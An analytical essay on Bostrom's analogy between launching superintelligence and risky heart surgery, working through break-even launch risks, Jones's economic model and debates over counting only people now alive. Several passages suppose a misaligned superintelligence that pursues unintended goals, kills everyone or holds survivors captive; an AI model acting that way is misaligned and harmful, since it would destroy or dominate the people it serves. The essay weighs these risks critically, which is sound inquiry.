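# Is building advanced AI like risky surgery for a terminal illness?

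## What does the surgery analogy claim, and who makes it?

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at almost all intellectual work, from designing drugs to planning a war. Several companies are trying to build it. Some researchers think it would probably kill everyone and want governments to forbid it, while others expect it to cure most diseases. The surgery analogy is a way to weigh these two prospects. It compares launching superintelligence to performing an operation that may kill a patient who will certainly die without it.

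The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest statement of the analogy in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He describes a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who, if untreated, can expect to live several more months, with a small but slowly rising daily risk of a fatal cardiac event. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the day, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much he cares about years far in the future, how much better life would be after a cure, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Bostrom thinks each of these factors has a clear parallel in the decision about AI.

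| The heart patient | The decision about AI |
|---|---|
| Coronary disease | Ageing, illness and accidents, which kill about 170,000 people a day, plus dangers to civilization from sources other than AI |
| The operation | Launching superintelligence |
| Death on the operating table | Everyone dies, for instance because the AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend |
| The surgeon | The developers, with whatever safety methods they have by then |
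| Recovery | Long life in youthful health, in a richer and safer world |
| Waiting for a better surgeon | Delaying the launch while safety research advances and people go on dying |

The analogy is inexact in places. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may arrive gradually, with no clear moment of launch. He assumes a single launch date because it makes the trade-off easier to see, and he expects the reasoning to apply to messier cases. He does not say who the surgeon is. The natural reading is that the developers are, but a patient would want to know that they also stand to profit from the operation.

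The analogy has a bigger mismatch in timing. The heart patient has months to live. The people in Bostrom's calculations have 40 years left on average, and he supposes that a successful launch would give them about 1,400. That is the same ratio as six months to seventeen and a half years, so the cases are alike in proportion. But a year's delay would probably kill the heart patient, while nearly everyone else would survive it. The analogy therefore makes the case for hurrying look stronger than the paper's own numbers do.

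### The terms of the trade-off

Launch risk is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone. People in the field often call it P(doom).

Background risk is the danger that remains if nobody builds superintelligence. People would still die, perhaps from a stroke at seventy or a car crash at twenty, and civilization could still collapse or humanity go extinct, perhaps through nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The term "existential risk" covers only human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. It includes a pandemic that kills everyone or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow, but not a war that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild.

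A hazard rate measures background risk as the chance per year of dying, or of civilization ending. If the rate is constant, life expectancy is one divided by it, so a 2.5% yearly chance of death means an average of 40 years of remaining life. Bostrom uses this rate for the world without superintelligence. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the 8 billion people alive, because most people are not yet old. A constant 2.5% rate therefore gives about three times as many deaths in the first year of a delay as would occur, which makes short delays look more harmful than they are.

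### Why not Russian roulette?

The heart patient analogy is meant to replace a comparison with Russian roulette. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that building even the safer sorts of advanced AI would amount to playing the game with humanity, "with a live round in almost every chamber". They argued that controlling a superintelligent system would require people to explain and predict its choices, and to check both the explanations and the predictions. They believe that people cannot do this for a mind far beyond their own, and therefore that no amount of effort can solve the problem.

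Bostrom also cites remarks that Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made in Geneva in April 2024. Russell was still using the comparison in February 2026, when he said at a summit in New Delhi that it was a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with every human being on earth (Fortune, 2026).

Bostrom objects that there is no safe option of walking away, only a choice between paths with different hazards. A man who declines to play Russian roulette gives up nothing worth having, and his risk of death returns to what it was before, but a heart patient who declines surgery soon dies anyway. Hunt and Yampolskiy end by recommending a pause because there is "no hurry to develop superintelligence". Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day counts against that claim more than against anything in their account of the control problem.

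Bostrom could grant his opponents that the risk is as high as playing Russian roulette with five rounds in a six-chamber revolver, about 83%, and still disagree with them about whether to launch. In his simplest model, launching now beats never launching at any launch risk below 97%. If his opponents mean that death is certain, the disagreement disappears, since nobody would choose an operation that no patient survives.

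In Russell's version of the Russian roulette analogy, the players point the gun at other people, and Bostrom's comparison to a heart patient doesn't answer that objection. Bostrom's reply gives the gamble a purpose, so a sensible person might take it for himself, but a company that takes it for eight billion others is in a different position.

### Two things that might be dying

Part of the surgery analogy's appeal comes from Bostrom's response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

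The symmetry is partly a matter of wording, and people often confuse the two claims. Yudkowsky and Soares mean that everyone dies at once and there are no later generations. In the retort, people die one at a time over the next century or so, as they always have, and leave behind children, cities and libraries.

One claim is that each individual now alive will die without superintelligence. With present medicine, this is as close to certain as anything in the argument. It is still unknown whether superintelligence would cure ageing, and whether something less dangerous could.

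The other holds that society itself is declining or in danger, so humanity as a whole needs the operation. This is a contestable forecast. Bostrom asserts a mild form of it, saying that people face some existential risk even without AI and that this risk "looks set to increase" as other powerful technologies emerge. He does not estimate this risk. His basic calculation includes only the rate at which individuals die, although a later variation doubles that rate to represent a world that near-human AI has made more dangerous.

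Either claim could be true without the other. Everyone in a stable and prosperous society would still die, and the case for the surgery would then rest on what the living stand to gain from much longer lives. Doctors might also learn to halt ageing through ordinary research while the risk of nuclear war stayed the same. Bostrom accepts that the argument needs at least one of the two illnesses. In a reply to readers under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, even the interests of those now alive would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

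So a reader can agree that every person is dying without agreeing that humanity is, because the evidence for the first claim gives almost no support to the second.

### What the paper leaves out

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who exist now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves possible future generations for another paper. By his account, earlier work on the same trade-off, including his own, has mostly taken the impersonal view, on which the lives of possible future people count as well. That earlier work includes a 2021 model by Binder, which compares the background risk that builds up during a delay with the one-off risk of a launch. It also includes a 2024 study by Jones, who asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction.

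He also limits himself to what he calls mundane considerations, which most educated people would not find outlandish once they accepted the premise of advanced AI. This excludes aliens, theology, digital minds with moral status, and the hypothesis that the world is a simulation. He thinks these topics are important but hard to handle, and fears they would obscure simpler points.

The models also omit the equivalent of a patient who survives surgery badly maimed. In them, the launch either kills everyone or leads to a life worth having. One commenter on the forum objected that a nearly successful launch could leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including that outcome would lower the launch risk that a prudent patient could accept.

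Bostrom also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives, and he lists many ways in which a clumsy pause might backfire, such as driving the work underground or into less cooperative states. For those who want a motto, he offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means moving fast towards AGI (AI that roughly matches people) and being ready to slow down before full deployment.

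Two texts of Bostrom's paper are in circulation, both numbered version 1.0, and they differ at an important point. In the PDF on his website, Bostrom writes that "it becomes clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the version he posted on the discussion site LessWrong, this becomes "plausible". The softer word is right, because the launch risk at which life expectancy would still rise depends on how far superintelligence would lengthen life. By Bostrom's own figures, if ageing remained untreated and a successful launch added only 20 years to the average 40 that people have left, launching would raise life expectancy only if the launch risk were below about 33%. He also assumes in his models that people now alive would receive the benefits. In both texts, however, he goes on to make the same bold claim that the conclusion holds even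 under highly pessimistic assumptions about misaligned AI.

In a preface to the forum text, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He says he had also meant to analyse the timing that would minimize existential risk, but set this aside for future work "which might never get done".

### How readers took it

The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract of Bostrom's paper without comment in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, called the paper "a bit of a shock" to those who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

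The conclusion was surprising because of Bostrom's earlier work. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, he had argued that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they make existential catastrophe less likely. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* ended by presenting the reduction of existential risk as the main moral priority, at least from an impersonal perspective. Now he was finding that long delays are seldom worthwhile. Häggström saw that Bostrom had not changed his mind about the danger. Bostrom still treats extinction as a serious possibility and does not welcome AI as humanity's replacement, but he has changed whose interests he counts. Häggström found earlier hints of the new direction in an October 2025 interview and, looking back, in the 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, which defends the prospect of a meaningful life after superintelligence.

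He complained that the paper's stated restriction to existing people works as a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion and disown it as mere calculation. In his view, a researcher is responsible both for what he publishes now and for what he puts off. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, similarly predicted in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people would quote the surgery metaphor and the harbour motto in favour of acceleration and forget the assumptions. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

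Kulveit also criticized the metaphor itself, which he read as ignoring the patient's wishes and letting a utilitarian planner decide whether and when to operate. Bostrom replied that the surgery patient presumably makes the final decision, and that one can lay out the trade-offs to inform a choice without settling who should make it.

He answered the wider charge by saying that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He said it might be one element in a more plausible mixture, and that philosophers routinely work out what a single position implies. That is a fair defence of the models, whose assumptions he states, but a weaker defence of the analogy. Another commenter, who posts as habryka, pointed out that the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without any condition, although the verdict depends on counting only people who exist now.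 The abstract has the same fault to a lesser degree, since the comparison comes in its first sentence and the restriction in its second.

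## How much risk of death would make the operation worthwhile?

In Bostrom's simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now, which gives people 1,400 more years on average if it succeeds, and never launching it, which leaves them 40. Call the launch risk x. Launching then offers a chance of 1 − x of getting the 1,400 years and a chance of x of getting nothing, so it raises life expectancy whenever

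(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

The break-even risk is about 97%. If the chance that launching advanced AI kills everyone is lower than that, launching now gives people a higher average life expectancy than never launching. Even with a 90% chance that everyone would die at once, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140.

### Where the 40 and the 1,400 come from

The 40 years is world life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age of people now alive, a little over 30, rounded. This method is crude, since someone who has already reached 60 can expect to live past 73. But even with 50 years instead of 40, the break-even risk is still 96%.

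The 1,400-year life expectancy comes from the death rate of young adults. In rich countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying in a given year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation medicine would lower everyone's risk to about 0.07% a year and keep it there, and one divided by 0.0007 is about 1,400. At that rate, about 7% of people would die in the first century, and half would be dead after about 970 years.

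He calls the figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, and because he ignores stranger possibilities such as copying a mind into a computer and keeping backups. But the figure is generous in other ways. It assumes that everyone now alive gets the treatment in time, that the treatment makes a ninety-year-old as healthy as a student, and that the world stays as safe as a rich country in peacetime for many centuries. If there were even a 0.1% chance each year after the launch of a disaster that killed everyone, life expectancy would fall from 1,400 years to about 580.

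The figure of 1,400 years is a modelling choice, not a forecast, but much lower figures lead to a similar conclusion. The break-even risk is still 93% at 580 years and 80% at 200 years. The result becomes sensitive to the chosen figure only when the gain is about as small as the lifespan people already have.

### The general formula

The same reasoning works for other death rates, and for a change in how good life is. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the chance after a successful one. Let q₀ and q₁ be weights for the quality of a year of life before and after. Health economists call a year weighted in this way a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. Without a launch, a person can expect q₀/m₀ QALYs. With one, he can expect (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better if

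x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

The table gives the break-even risk for several prizes, assuming 40 years of life without superintelligence.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 80 years | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 200 years | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |

In the 60-year row, ageing continues and the launch adds only 20 years. The break-even risk there is 33%, but it doubles if life becomes twice as good, so anyone who doubts that ageing can be cured has to estimate how much better life would be, without good evidence. In the 1,400-year row, quality makes almost no difference because the extra years alone already make the break-even risk very high.

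The formula also gives a year of life seven centuries from now the same weight as next year. Bostrom later considers people who care less about distant years, but only when choosing a launch date. Discounting also greatly changes the break-even risk. At 3% a year, Bostrom's middle value, 40 years of life expectancy shrink to the equivalent of 18 years and 1,400 shrink to 33, so the break-even risk drops from 97% to 44%. The risk also then depends heavily on age, at about 87% for someone with five years left and 31% for someone with seventy.

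It is debatable whether a prudent person should discount his own future in this way, but the 97% figure assumes that he doesn't discount it at all.

### If extra years are worth less and less

Another assumption is that 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value life this way. Few would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them immediately, even if heads also paid $10,000.

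He therefore tries a curve on which the value of a life grows more slowly than its length. Value is proportional to years raised to some power below one, and he reports that health-economics studies typically put that power between 0.65 and 0.85. His middle value is 0.74, which makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 and gives a break-even risk of 1 − (40/1,400)^0.74, or about 93%. The ends of the range give 90% and 95%. If the launch adds only 20 years, the curve lowers the break-even risk from 33% to 26%.

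This correction looks small, perhaps because the curve bends too little. Someone with a power of 0.74 would turn down Bostrom's coin flip but accept a 39% chance of dying tonight to double his lifespan. I doubt that many people would take the second gamble. Someone who would accept at most a 10% risk for a doubled lifespan has a power of about 0.15, and his break-even risk for 1,400 years is about 42%.

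If the value of extra years diminishes faster, the conclusion can reverse. Suppose the value of a life approaches a maximum as years are added, and 40 years already provides four-fifths of it. Then no lifespan justifies a launch risk above 20%. In the extreme case where value follows the logarithm of years, immediate death is infinitely bad, so no benefit justifies any risk. People don't behave this way, since they accept small risks of death for minor benefits, such as crossing a road to buy milk.

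Bostrom discusses a view of this kind, the "full cup" view that life past about seventy adds little. He thinks it confuses old age with the frailty and loneliness that now come with it. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living. But we can infer little from it, or from the studies behind the 0.74, about the value of a seven-hundredth year, so the curve is guesswork for most of the 1,400 years.

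### Money and medicine are different prizes

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied a similar gamble in which the main benefit is economic growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024) starts with a model that assumes advanced AI would make consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, and that each year of running it would carry a 1% risk of human extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figures.

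Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the extinction risk, which is 10 here, exceeds the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. That value is about six for an average American, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. The value rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and extra money benefits them less.

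How much extinction risk is worth accepting depends on a number that economists call γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades. Jones found that if the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year and γ is 1, society should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never switch the AI on for any γ from 1 to 2.

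His second model is closer to Bostrom's, because the whole extinction risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. In this model he also considered an AI that halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest extinction risk that would be worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
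|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good wealth can make a year of life. With γ at 3, even infinite wealth justifies no more than a 2.6% risk. Halving the death rate would justify a far larger risk because lower mortality is, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as existential risk.

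Jones applies a net discount rate of 1% a year, so with a 1% death rate the future is discounted at 2% a year in total. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable, just enough to offset a 25% risk of losing everything. With Bostrom's two death rates, the same calculation gives a break-even risk of about 69%.

The surgery analogy therefore depends on superintelligence improving medicine. If it made everyone rich but did nothing about ageing or disease, a prudent society with γ at 2 or 3 would accept a launch risk of a few percent at most. Jones's numbers are also a reason to doubt the columns in the earlier table where life becomes two or ten times better. With γ at 2, infinite wealth would make a year of an average American's life only about a sixth better. A larger improvement would have to come from something other than money, such as better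 health, or go to people who are much poorer. Jones notes that poor people have more reason to take this sort of gamble.

Still, his model doesn't settle how much long life is worth. It applies its curve to consumption within each year and then adds up the years, so apart from the discount, a person's 150th year counts as much as their 50th. Bostrom instead applies his curve to the total.

Jones also counts people who are not yet born. If AI brings no medical gain, discounting the future less lowers the risk he would tolerate. With γ at 2, the tolerable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises above 90%, because future generations would live longer too. The 90% figure depends heavily on the discount rate, which Jones chose so that the future with AI loses almost no weight over time, while the future without it still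 does. In his simpler example without discounting, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan. A utilitarian would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

### Survival in a state worse than death

Bostrom requires the quality weights in his formula to be positive, which excludes a life that is worse than no life, but such an outcome is easy to add.

Let z be the probability that people survive a launch but spend the same 1,400 years in a terrible condition, for example as captives of whoever controls the AI. Let k measure how bad a year of this is, compared with how good a year would be after a successful launch. With the quality of a good year unchanged from today, launching raises expected welfare only if

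x + (1 + k) × z < 97%.

If a bad year is as bad as a good year is good, k is 1, and each percentage point of risk of the terrible outcome counts as much as two points of extinction risk. A 5% chance of the terrible outcome lowers the break-even risk of extinction from 97% to 87%. If k is 10, the same 5% lowers it to 42%. If k is 100, a 1% chance of the terrible outcome rules out launching even with no risk of extinction.

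The long lifespan now counts against the operation. A captivity that lasted 40 years would barely affect the sum unless it were extremely bad, but the medicine that could give people 1,400 good years could also keep them alive in captivity for that long. Nobody has a sound way to estimate either z or k. Readers who think z is negligible can keep the original formula, but they should state that assumption, because the formula leaves z out.

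Permanent domination might not be worse than death, but the arithmetic then goes wrong in another way. Suppose a dictator controls the AI forever, and life under him is a tenth as good as life today. Over 1,400 years, that adds up to 140 years' worth of present life, which is more than 40. Eternal tyranny is therefore an improvement under the formula. Many people would refuse that bargain, and I think they would be right. They would lose a say in their own lives, and adding up years at a low weight is a poor way to measure that loss.

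Bostrom argues that because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, the highest tolerable probability of launching one could be above the break-even figure, "plausibly as high as 100%" on his assumptions. This is true if the survivors have lives worth living. But people who survive under an AI that does not share their aims are the most likely to end up in the terrible outcome, so he can't count their survival as a benefit without considering how they would live.

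### Long life for a few

The formula also assumes that everyone who survives gets the long life. Bostrom accepts that the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, and that the people who successfully launch the AI might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but he leaves these differences outside the scope of his paper.

The result changes considerably if only some survivors benefit. Suppose 1% of survivors get 1,400 years and everyone else keeps the usual 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then about 54 years, and the break-even risk is 25%. Even that figure is misleading, because most people would lose at a lower risk too. At a launch risk of 20%, the average would rise from 40 years to 43, but 99 people in every 100 would be risking death for other people's benefit, and their own life expectancy would fall from 40 years to 32.

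A person who doesn't know whether he will get the treatment might still accept a high risk. If his chance of getting it is one in ten, his break-even risk is 77%. The treatment also might not stay scarce for long. Drugs that are expensive to invent are often cheap to copy, and an AI able to cure ageing could probably also find a cheap way to make the cure. I find the objection more persuasive as a worry about deliberate exclusion. If a small group controlled the AI and didn't need anyone else's work or votes, it would have less reason to share.

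### Is a 97% risk the same as killing 97% of people?

Bostrom says in a footnote to his conclusions that the launch risk could be interpreted more generally as the expected fraction of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. A reader on LessWrong objected that this exposes something terrible in the model, which gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a certainty that 97% of people die while the remaining 3% get 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would call the second outcome monstrous, because with eight billion people alive it means killing about 7.8 billion of them so that 240 million can live much longer.

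The critic added that the first bargain, the one in the model, is worse because it carries a 97% chance that nobody is left, while the survivors of the second can have children and carry on with science and music. So anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the second, even though he finds it monstrous. He also tried to make the comparison fair by suggesting that a lottery could choose the survivors if it seems unjust for some people to be safe, and could draw whole groups of relatives and friends if it seems cruel to separate families.

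Bostrom replied that his calculation shows only that, under the stated assumptions, building advanced AI raises life expectancy at any risk of death up to 97%. He never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. The calculation leaves out matters such as distribution and the diminishing value of extra years, some of which his later models include. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to proceed, even if the two had the same results by some measure. A lottery would give everyone the same chance, but some people also care about equal outcomes, and the outcomes here would be extremely unequal.

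The first reply is correct about the mathematics, but Bostrom's wording invited the criticism. The table of break-even risks in his paper is titled "Acceptable AI-risk", and the abstract says that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". The later models don't remove the difficulty. In one case where people can wait for AI to become safer, launching at the best moment still carries a 32% risk. By the footnote's reasoning, that is equivalent to certain death for about two and a half billion people.

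The distinction between killing and allowing people to die matters to some extent. Most people judge a surgeon who loses a patient in a dangerous operation differently from a man who shoots someone, and a risk of deaths that nobody wants is different from a plan that requires them. But the distinction fits a government that declines to ban AI much better than a company that launches it. A company that went ahead believing the risk was 97% could hardly say that it had merely allowed the deaths. Bostrom is also appealing to moral considerations that his models leave out. If those count in his defence, other omitted considerations count too, including whether the people at risk agreed to it.

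The point about equality is the weakest of the three. An outcome in which everyone dies is perfectly equal, but very few egalitarians would think that makes it better than one in which 240 million people survive.

Jones noticed the same feature in his own model. He wrote that a 10% chance of extinction and the death of 10% of the population are the same from an individual's standpoint, but that many people feel they should not count the same, which could justify accepting less risk. The difference can't arise for a heart patient, because only one life is at risk. Someone who thinks only of his own survival can use the 97% figure as it stands, if he accepts its assumptions. Anyone deciding for all of humanity also has to consider that the deaths would happen together, which average life expectancy doesn't reflect.

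## Is the dying patient civilization, or the people now alive?

Humanity can outlast everyone now alive, so the deaths of individuals don't show that humanity is terminally ill. The University of Oxford, for example, has outlived some thirty generations of students and teachers. People who use the surgery analogy often argue that humanity has little to lose by gambling on AI because everyone is going to die anyway, but this draws a conclusion about humanity from a premise about individuals.

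Bostrom retorts that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence, then adds that "most people are already dead". That is true, but it counts against treating humanity as the patient, because roughly a hundred billion people have died and civilization has carried on.

| | People now alive | Civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches superintelligence | They die one at a time, mostly of age and illness | It continues, unless another disaster ends it |
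| The launch succeeds | They may live for many centuries | It continues, perhaps in less danger |
| The launch fails | They die at once | It ends |

If a launch fails, each person now alive loses about 40 years of life compared with never launching, and civilization loses its entire future. A commenter on Bostrom's paper complained that a failed operation of this kind would also kill everyone else now living and prevent all later generations, and asked what parent would risk his children's lives that way. A closer medical comparison would be an operation that, if it went wrong, killed the patient's whole family and ended the family line.

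Anyone who argues for the operation on behalf of the living alone therefore has to explain why nobody else counts.

### Two ways to count

Suppose that waiting thirty years would cut the launch risk from 20% to 10%, and that a quarter of the people now alive would die during the wait.

On the person-affecting view, the best launch date is the one that is best for people alive today. If the launch happens now, each of them has an 80% chance of surviving it. If it happens in thirty years, the average person has a 75% chance of living that long and then a 90% chance of surviving the launch, or 67.5% overall. If survivors can expect to live 1,400 years, launching now gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years, compared with less than 980 if they wait, so on this view they should launch now.

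On the impersonal view, the deaths during the wait are still bad, but what matters most is whether anyone will be alive in a thousand or a million years. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the launch if it launches now, and a 90% chance if it waits thirty years. So it should wait, unless there is more than an 11% chance that some other disaster would end it during those years.

The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the best-known defence of the person-affecting view in *Moral Problems of Population* (1973). He argued that morality requires us to make people happy but is "neutral about making happy people". A couple who decide not to have a child don't harm the child, because the child never exists. By the same reasoning, extinction harms the people it kills but not the people who would have come after them.

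The view also prevents the interests of people now alive from being outweighed by those of a vast number of possible future people. One defender of Bostrom's approach argued that if possible future people count, there could be more than 10²³ of them, and the eight billion who exist become a rounding error in every decision. He called this "a ghastly moral stance". In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit identified a related problem, which he named the Repugnant Conclusion. If we judge populations by their total welfare, then for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

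Parfit also gave a strong argument against the person-affecting view. Imagine a society that uses up its natural resources, lives well for two centuries and leaves misery afterwards. The policy changes whom people meet and when they have children, so the people alive after two centuries would not have existed under a more careful policy. If their lives are still just worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off. Yet the policy was surely bad, so it seems an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular.

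In the same book, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the earth could remain habitable for about another billion years.

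The LessWrong commenter habryka objected that if earlier generations had followed the reasoning in Bostrom's model, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Suppose that people in 1350 had 25 years left on average, and that an alchemist truthfully offered them an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing everyone. Drinking it would raise their life expectancy to 70 years. If they counted only themselves, they should drink it, even though everything since 1350 would then almost certainly be lost. They should refuse if the chance of success were below about 2%, and no actual alchemist could have offered even that.

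Another reader asked whether ten happy, ageless people would be many times better than a society of ten happy people that renews itself through birth and death. Over 1,400 years, both societies contain 14,000 years of life. If we add up welfare and ignore whose it is, they are equally good. But for the ten people alive at the start, 1,400 years of ageless life is worth 35 times as much as the 40 years they would ordinarily have left. Neither answer seems quite right. Death is a loss to the person who dies and to his friends, and a newborn doesn't make up for it, but the lives of the later generations are surely worth something.

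### What Bostrom argued in 2003

*Astronomical Waste* is the classic statement of the impersonal case. Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than about advancing technology quickly. An enormous number of people could live if humanity settled other star systems, and every year of delay wastes starlight that could have supported them. But stars and galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If a successful civilization would last a billion years, raising the chance of one by a percentage point adds ten million years on average.

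In a shorter part of the same paper, Bostrom considered a utilitarian who gives no weight to people who might have existed but never will. For him, extinction would mainly cut about 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people then alive, a terrible loss but one comparable to the toll of poverty and disease. Bostrom added that it would be rash to put the chance of radical life extension within current lifetimes below 1%. If people now alive might gain immense lifespans, this utilitarian has to balance their risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a global catastrophe, which gives him a reason to want fast technological progress.

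The 2026 paper quantifies a conclusion that Bostrom had sketched in 2003, but the change in emphasis surprised Häggström. Bostrom originally presented both verdicts side by side, so readers could see that the answer depended on who counts, whereas the 2026 paper gives the impersonal verdict one sentence in a footnote.

### Does the assumption settle the answer?

habryka thought so. He said that the choice of ethical framework "trivially overdetermines the answer": if humanity should gamble as much as it takes on immortality for the living, and only AI can provide it, then humanity should gamble everything on AI.

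He was half right. Counting only the living doesn't by itself imply that anyone should launch. Someone who counts only the living but discounts the future at 3% a year has a break-even risk of 44% instead of 97%. But the assumption does imply that extinction is no worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. For many critics that is the main point in dispute, and no later refinement of the model changes it.

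The other charge habryka made was less fair. He compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who wants to live and doesn't care how many others he kills. But Bostrom's calculation gives all eight billion people equal weight, so it is not selfish in that sense. One commenter noted that people who devote much of their lives to helping others sincerely hold person-affecting views, because they doubt that creating new happy people is altruistic while others suffer. In reply, habryka said he meant the narrower view that only the welfare of living people matters, not their wishes about anything else.

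Bostrom had said that he was working out only one element of a mixed view, and he compared that element to a caucus in a "moral parliament". Someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct gives each theory seats in proportion to how likely they think it is, and imagines the delegates bargaining. If the person instead weighted each theory's values by its probability and added them up, the huge numbers in *Astronomical Waste* would outweigh everything else, even if that paper's view had only a 1% chance of being right. A likely bargain would be a delay that does the living little harm and removes much of the danger. Bostrom hasn't worked out how long that delay would be, so he can't yet derive a launch date from the mixed view he thinks more plausible.

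Bostrom also argued that governments already use a far narrower standard than his, since voters and politicians give little weight to people who might exist in future millennia and not much to foreigners. habryka answered that governments plan decades ahead on climate and centuries ahead on nuclear waste. He was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily until they died. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such long-term concerns than on comforts for the present population, and may even harm future generations on balance by leaving them large debts. He claimed only that "benefit current citizens" is a less bad description of what governments do than "benefit all possible future people equally".

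That is probably true, but it compares two extremes. A government can care more about today's citizens than about their great-grandchildren and still care a great deal whether those great-grandchildren exist. The point about foreigners also counts against Bostrom's calculation, which gives foreigners and citizens equal weight. Bostrom's earlier papers rest on an impersonal view that is even further from what governments do, and he made a stronger point when he asked whether habryka would condemn those too. habryka said that he liked those papers and thought they came closer to real decision-making.

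### What do living people want?

A person-affecting calculation could include everything that living people care about, and many of them care about what happens after their deaths. Kulveit gave examples: people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. A count of quality-adjusted life years includes none of these wishes.

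Bostrom answered each of them. He said that advanced AI might help people understand the world better, and that most people already treat the devices they use as black boxes. He had discussed concern for relatives in the paper. A grandmother may want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more years to lose, but Bostrom thinks young people who love their parents and grandparents have a reason to want an earlier one, so the two roughly cancel out. This argument works only for living relatives, because concern for unborn descendants favours caution and no launch can help ancestors who are already dead.

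Bostrom said that wanting the world not to end belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside. But if a living person wants humanity to continue, that is also a preference of an existing person. His paper mentions preferences about future generations only in a footnote, among reasons why people might not favour the launch date that suits their narrow self-interest. He is entitled to leave these preferences out of a model of self-interest, but the result then describes what is good for living people in only one respect, and they may care more about other things.

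The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people care about humanity's future more than they realize. He considered a world, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people can no longer have children but everyone alive lives out a normal life. He thought many activities would then seem pointless, from cancer research to writing history, and concluded that in some ways humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. He relied on his sense of how people would react, not on a survey.

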